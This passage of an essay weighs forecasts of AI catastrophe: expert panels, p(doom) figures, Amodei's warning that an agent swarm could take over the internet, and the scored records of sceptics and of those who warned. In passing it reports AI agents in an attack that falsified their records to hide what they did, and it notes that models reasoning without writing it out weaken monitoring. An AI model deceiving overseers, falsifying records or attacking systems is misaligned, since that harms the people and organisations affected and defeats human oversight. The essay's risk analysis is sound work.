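Forecasters can estimate the danger separately by assuming that AI has reached the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biology in a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed controls on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

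A risk of 1.5% a year, if it stayed the same, would add up to about 14% over a decade (1 − 0.985^10), compared with about 3% at the original rate. OpenAI's o3 already met the condition in 2025, though most of the experts had not expected this before 2030. But the laboratory trial that summer found that good answers were not enough for beginners to complete the work. The experts had probably treated the test as a sign that AI could give practical help, so their 1.5% may be too high for o3.

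Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) took the same approach to AI catastrophe in general. Between 19 May and 10 June, LEAP's members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave one estimate for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and another for a rapid scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

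| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

On these figures, the critics are right that capability makes a great difference. In the slow world, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is below 0.1%. But it rises to 2% by the end of the century, presumably because AI that is only an assistant in 2030 could become much more capable over the following seventy years.

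The figures also suggest that people could disagree greatly about the pace of progress without ending up far apart on risk. Someone who gave the rapid world a 20% chance and the slow world the rest would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). Someone who gave the rapid world an 80% chance, four times as high, would put the risk at 8.4%, a little more than twice as high.

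Participants who gave lower estimates often expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before AI could kill so many people. Those who gave higher estimates thought rapid progress would leave too little time for governments to act. In the next wave, the same panel considered AI's benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy, one of the benefits people would give up by slowing AI down.

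The panel made all of its risk forecasts before the attack on Hugging Face, the release of GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic, so the forecasts may already be out of date.

Paul Christiano gave his estimates after these events. He invented much of the training method that made chatbots usable and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that the risk of AI taking over in that time is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The 10% allows for the possibility that developers do slow down, so dividing it by a third doesn't give his estimate of how likely superintelligence would be to take over. If developers pressed ahead at full speed, he would put the risk well above 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November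 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome in that case.

### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most specific warning of the autumn in a 12 September essay arguing that the industry should slow down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports his worry that in six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", meaning a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

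Security specialists interviewed by Sabin (2026) for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* were divided. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms of AI agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, since it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and compared it to a science-fiction plot whose author doesn't have to explain how the story gets from concept to reality.

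Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs on the victims' devices, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and a lot of computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off, and if it uses an open one, somebody has to pay for the hardware. Most hijacked devices could not run a frontier model, so hijacking more of them would not provide the computing power. This makes a lasting takeover much less likely than a short, very expensive attack, and Madduluri's point about software providers supports only the possibility of the short attack.

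Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, but his forecast will be hard to score even after that. He didn't say what would count as taking over the internet. He also wrote about what a swarm could be capable of, not what one would do, so he could still have been right if nothing happens by then. A test in a large simulated network might help settle it if someone said beforehand what result would count.

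Several of the other forecasts are easier to check:

| Who | Forecast | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | The FBI's count of cybercrime losses for 2026 is $25 billion if AI progress is slow, $31 billion if it is rapid | 2027, when the FBI publishes the figure |
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | November 2027 |
| Erdil | AI can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots can fold laundry at about human speed | End of 2027 |
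| Legg | 65% chance of minimal AGI | End of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher probably exists, if nobody slows down | End of 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 |

Erdil's forecasts are the easiest of these to score, because almost anyone could tell whether a robot had folded a shirt. Legg's and Patel's depend on agreement about what counts as human ability, which people have argued about for as long as AI has existed. Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no slowdown, so if the companies do slow down, as Amodei wants, nobody will ever know whether they were right.

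### Probabilities of doom

People in the industry often give a single number, their "p(doom)", without giving a date or explaining how they reached it. Axios collected some of the best-known ones in September. Roman Yampolskiy's was 99.99%, Elon Musk's about 20% and Amodei's between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said 10% to 20%. LeCun gave no figure but called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Andrew Ng put the chance of extinction this century at one in 10 million, about one two-millionth of Musk's estimate.

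These estimates cover different outcomes. Some are for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that might kill nobody. They also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for a decade, which works out to at least 1% a year if the risk is steady. Christiano gives about 10% for a single year, but for a takeover rather than extinction.

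Hinton doesn't take such numbers very seriously, including his own. He said on CNN that anyone who offers one is making "a wild guess" from gut feeling. Still, someone who guesses 15% evidently doesn't think the scenarios are science fiction, unlike someone who guesses one in 10 million. But the difference between Hinton's range and Amodei's means nothing, and an average of the numbers would also be a guess.

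The insiders journalists quote are also not a random sample. People who think the danger is high are more likely to go into AI safety, and a striking number makes a better headline. The surveys and panels partly correct for this, and their medians are mostly lower than the famous estimates.

### Why nobody can check these probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Groups of forecasters can be quite well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a recent study of about a million questions on forecasting platforms. The predictions generally matched how often things happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

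Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many similar cases, especially when the probabilities are small. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. That result would occur 37% of the time if the true chance of each event were 1%, and about 5% of the time if it were 3%. So even 100 cases may not be enough to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. There are no past AI catastrophes to check forecasts against, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

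Waiting until the end of the century will not settle the matter either. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, Anna, who said 1%, will have done better than Ben, who said 20%. But she gave that outcome a 99% chance and he gave it 80%, so the evidence favours her by a factor of only about 1.24 (0.99/0.80). Someone who initially thought them equally credible would end up about 55% confident in Anna's view.

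There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so forecasters have to choose a comparison. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to very different answers. Nobody knows how much of superforecasters' skill carries over to this question, because they earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and prices over a year or two, where they could look up how often such things had happened before.

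The wording of a question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked others to give odds, and showed them examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million. Experts are probably harder to sway, but the two AI Impacts questions suggest that wording affects their answers too.

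Forecasters also influence one another. For both groups in the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Giving weight to peers' views makes sense if the peers are well informed. But when a hundred people at a few companies all give about 10%, their answers may be closer to one independent estimate than to a hundred.

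Conditional forecasts don't show whether the condition causes the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates this with elections. The economy may do badly after a party wins, but perhaps the party won because the economy was already doing badly. Similarly, AI may progress fastest when companies are racing and governments are weak, conditions that would make AI more dangerous at any level of capability. LEAP's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress may therefore overstate how much of the danger comes from the progress itself.

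AI systems might eventually help with this. They now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test how well AI systems predict the effects of a single change. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and replay it from there as often as they like, which is impossible in the real world. AI progress itself is harder to forecast, and Alexander writes that both people and AI have underestimated it every year.

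Forecasters can also ask about smaller disasters, which are likely enough that the forecasts can be scored. In the May and June wave, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who had been much less worried than experts about extinction, gave it 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. That makes the overall chance of one by 2031 roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires AI that can outwit humanity.

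## Whose predictions have held up?

Since 2022, most forecasters, whether or not they worry about catastrophe, have underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming. Predictions that AI would soon take over ordinary office work or spread highly effective propaganda have mostly been too bold. The unexpectedly fast progress is a problem for critics who assume dangerous AI is a long way off, but the overly bold predictions are a reason to be careful with the dates in catastrophe scenarios.

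### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the fairest comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions and someone else graded their answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. On four of them, AI did much better than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

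| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters, who were also much less worried about extinction, did worse on all four questions. The four results aren't independent, because better language models raise scores on every test. The experts' real advantage is therefore probably closer to the factor of two to four on any single question than to the factor of about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) that independent results would give.

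Superforecasters' caution made their forecasts more accurate elsewhere. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Over all the questions that had answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried about the long term, and found correlations close to zero. So neither the superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad nor their general accuracy is good evidence of whether their low estimates of extinction risk are right.

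### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who is worried about AI catastrophe, publishes numerical forecasts and then writes about her mistakes. On 14 January 2026, she predicted in her blog Planned Obsolescence that METR's longest reported 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours.

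She had some reason not to go higher. A year earlier she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in a forecasting survey. (She made the opposite mistake about money, predicting that the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $17 billion by December 2025, when it reached $30.5 billion.)

Within weeks of the January forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) called the forecast "much too conservative" and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, falls between the two forecasts. The first was therefore too low, although the result is near the top of its range, and the revision may have been too high. It's hard to be sure, because METR changed its tasks and the forecaster had doubted that anyone could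 measure such long horizons.

In January she had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing each harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August, which she reached with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task | Verdict | Harder task | Verdict |
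|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | On track | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done, but possible this year |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
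| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Yet her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, and in August it was roughly on track to do so. Her predictions were least accurate in mathematics, where AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check. Some of her readers doubted, though, that the agents could write up the results well enough to publish.

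The wedding is the most useful of the failures because planning one is hard for the same reasons that secretly undermining an organisation would be. It means dealing with many people over several months, with no program to check each decision. Plenty of people would pay for an AI wedding planner, and Cotra was sure she would have heard of one that worked without human help if one existed.

Cotra's biggest surprise was how AI agents behave. After helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, she listed five things she had got wrong beforehand, including how many agents took part, what their goals were and how far they would go to falsify their records. In each case the truth was more serious than she had assumed. She already believed that AI might escape human control, so her surprise is better evidence than a complacent person's would be that the agents' behaviour went beyond what informed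 people expected.

Other specialists have also underestimated AI this year. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected to find that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

*Think Fast* made a larger error. It measured how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters for safety because people monitor models partly by reading what they write. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this time horizon would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Its follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even the low end exceeds the 2028 forecast, more than a year early.

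### The sceptics' record

Gary Marcus has a good record on what AI would fail to do in 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for that year as correct, including that artificial general intelligence would not arrive and that agents would be unreliable. Marcus graded these predictions himself, but in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt describes an outside review of 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter, which found him right more often than wrong on those that could be tested.

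Some of the people he was arguing with made poor predictions. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that this had not happened by September. More than a year after the prediction, Anthropic said Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, so Amodei was right that AI would write much more code but wrong about how soon.

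Agents also disappointed people in 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. Marcus told Newport that the language models behind such agents could never deliver what the companies had promised.

In programming, at least, predictions about what AI would never do have held up poorly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later he tried newer ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin (2026), who recounts this in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, admits that his own timing was poor, because he had just made a video explaining why experts had become less excited about AI. He could see no progress on the obstacles people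 had blamed, such as AI's inability to keep learning after training. He attributes the improvement to more computing power, data and reinforcement learning, which made each step reliable enough for agents to complete long tasks.

Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble. That looks wrong so far, since Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026, according to Wiblin. But Marcus also said that valuations "may go up before they fall", so almost no share price in 2026 could have proved him wrong. His forecast that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 has held up so far, at least under demanding definitions.

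Yann LeCun has made fewer predictions with dates. According to a summary of his appearance on the Big Technology Podcast, he argued that language models cannot reason or plan and can never make scientific discoveries, because discovery means asking new questions as well as answering old ones. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is evidence against his claim about planning. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which shows that language models can add something new to science. But people had posed the question, and agents still do poorly when they have to choose their own, so his claim about discovery, as he defined it, has held up better than the geometry result might suggest.

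LeCun also expects the industry to hit a dead end after spending hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a January New York Times report quoted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026). He set no date, so a year or two of rapid progress wouldn't refute him.

Marcus has done more than LeCun to make his views testable. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only if AI's chance of success is above about 91% (20,000/22,000).

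Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help. Even if AI managed the other seven, such as learning new video games and writing legal briefs without invented cases, Marcus would still win unless it also managed one of these three. He could therefore win even if AI became extremely dangerous, for example by becoming able to attack a power grid, which doesn't require skill at writing screenplays.

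### The record of those who warned

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most warnings because it makes specific, dated predictions. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. Lifland expected AI to surpass human programmers in 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. He now thinks his date looks closer to the truth.

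The group has graded the scenario twice. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The table combines results from both assessments.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
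| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Gap between the best US and Chinese models in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
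| China concentrates its AI development in one national effort | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The improvement between the two marks is slightly overstated, because in August the group dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among its worst misses. The group was open about this change and about its biggest error, which was predicting that a survey would show growing public attention to AI. The survey result hardly moved.

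The group moved its forecasts for automated programming later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In February, critics could fairly say that progress was slower than the scenario had predicted. By November, METR's finding about Anthropic indicated that AI was contributing more to research than the scenario had predicted. Because the same scenario can overestimate progress on programming tests and underestimate it on what may matter most for recursive self-improvement, a single percentage for its overall pace doesn't mean much.

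Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027* and isn't a neutral judge. Of the three misses Alexander lists, two were events that came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, namely US limits on chip exports to China and AI's victory over people at the board game Diplomacy. The third was a predicted harm, a rise in AI-generated propaganda, that did not arrive. Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* group as acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared".

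Fear of AI-written propaganda had already led to the best-known false alarm about a particular model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text and spam. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution, not a prediction of disaster, and the delay did little harm. But because of the episode, many people in the field came to distrust a company that calls its own product dangerous.

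Forecasts of automation have failed for much longer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, now among the most prominent people warning about extinction from AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton was looking at how well AI could read scans, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

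At least one mistake on this side understated the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that freely available models would fall behind and matter less. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this the essay's clearest miss. Criminals now use those models, among other tools, for AI-assisted hacking, so the world is more exposed to misuse than he expected.

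Anthropic, a company that warns about AI, said it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, a bold forecast whose deadline is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term more precisely and gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood's researchers study how to keep control of AI systems that can't be trusted, so people can evidently worry about AI without accepting the earliest dates.

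### What a track record is worth

When critics underestimate AI, they weaken only the part of their argument that depends on AI staying weak. The superforecasters who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance were wrong about how soon AI would be good at mathematics. Their error is a reason to distrust anyone who says AI won't be able to do some checkable task, such as hacking, for decades. But it isn't evidence about whether capable AI would turn on people, or whether people could stop it.

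The absence of a catastrophe so far only slightly favours the critics, because few of those warning of one expected it by now. In January Cotra put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control during 2026 at 0.5% and wrote that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen, so a year without one will hardly count against that forecast. *AI 2027* places the first mass killing in 2030.

Four years without a catastrophe would not refute even a much more extreme forecast. Someone who gave catastrophe a 20% chance in each year from 2023 to 2026 would still have put the chance of seeing none at 41% (0.8^4). That forecast would look worse than one from a critic who predicted no catastrophe, but not absurdly worse.

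Predicting that nothing will happen is an easy way to build a good record. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur. The same rule would have done well on pandemics in every year from 2010 to 2019. It is most misleading about rare and enormous events, because the harm from missing one may outweigh the benefit of all its correct predictions.

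The next batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years are more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The first 38 questions couldn't show this.
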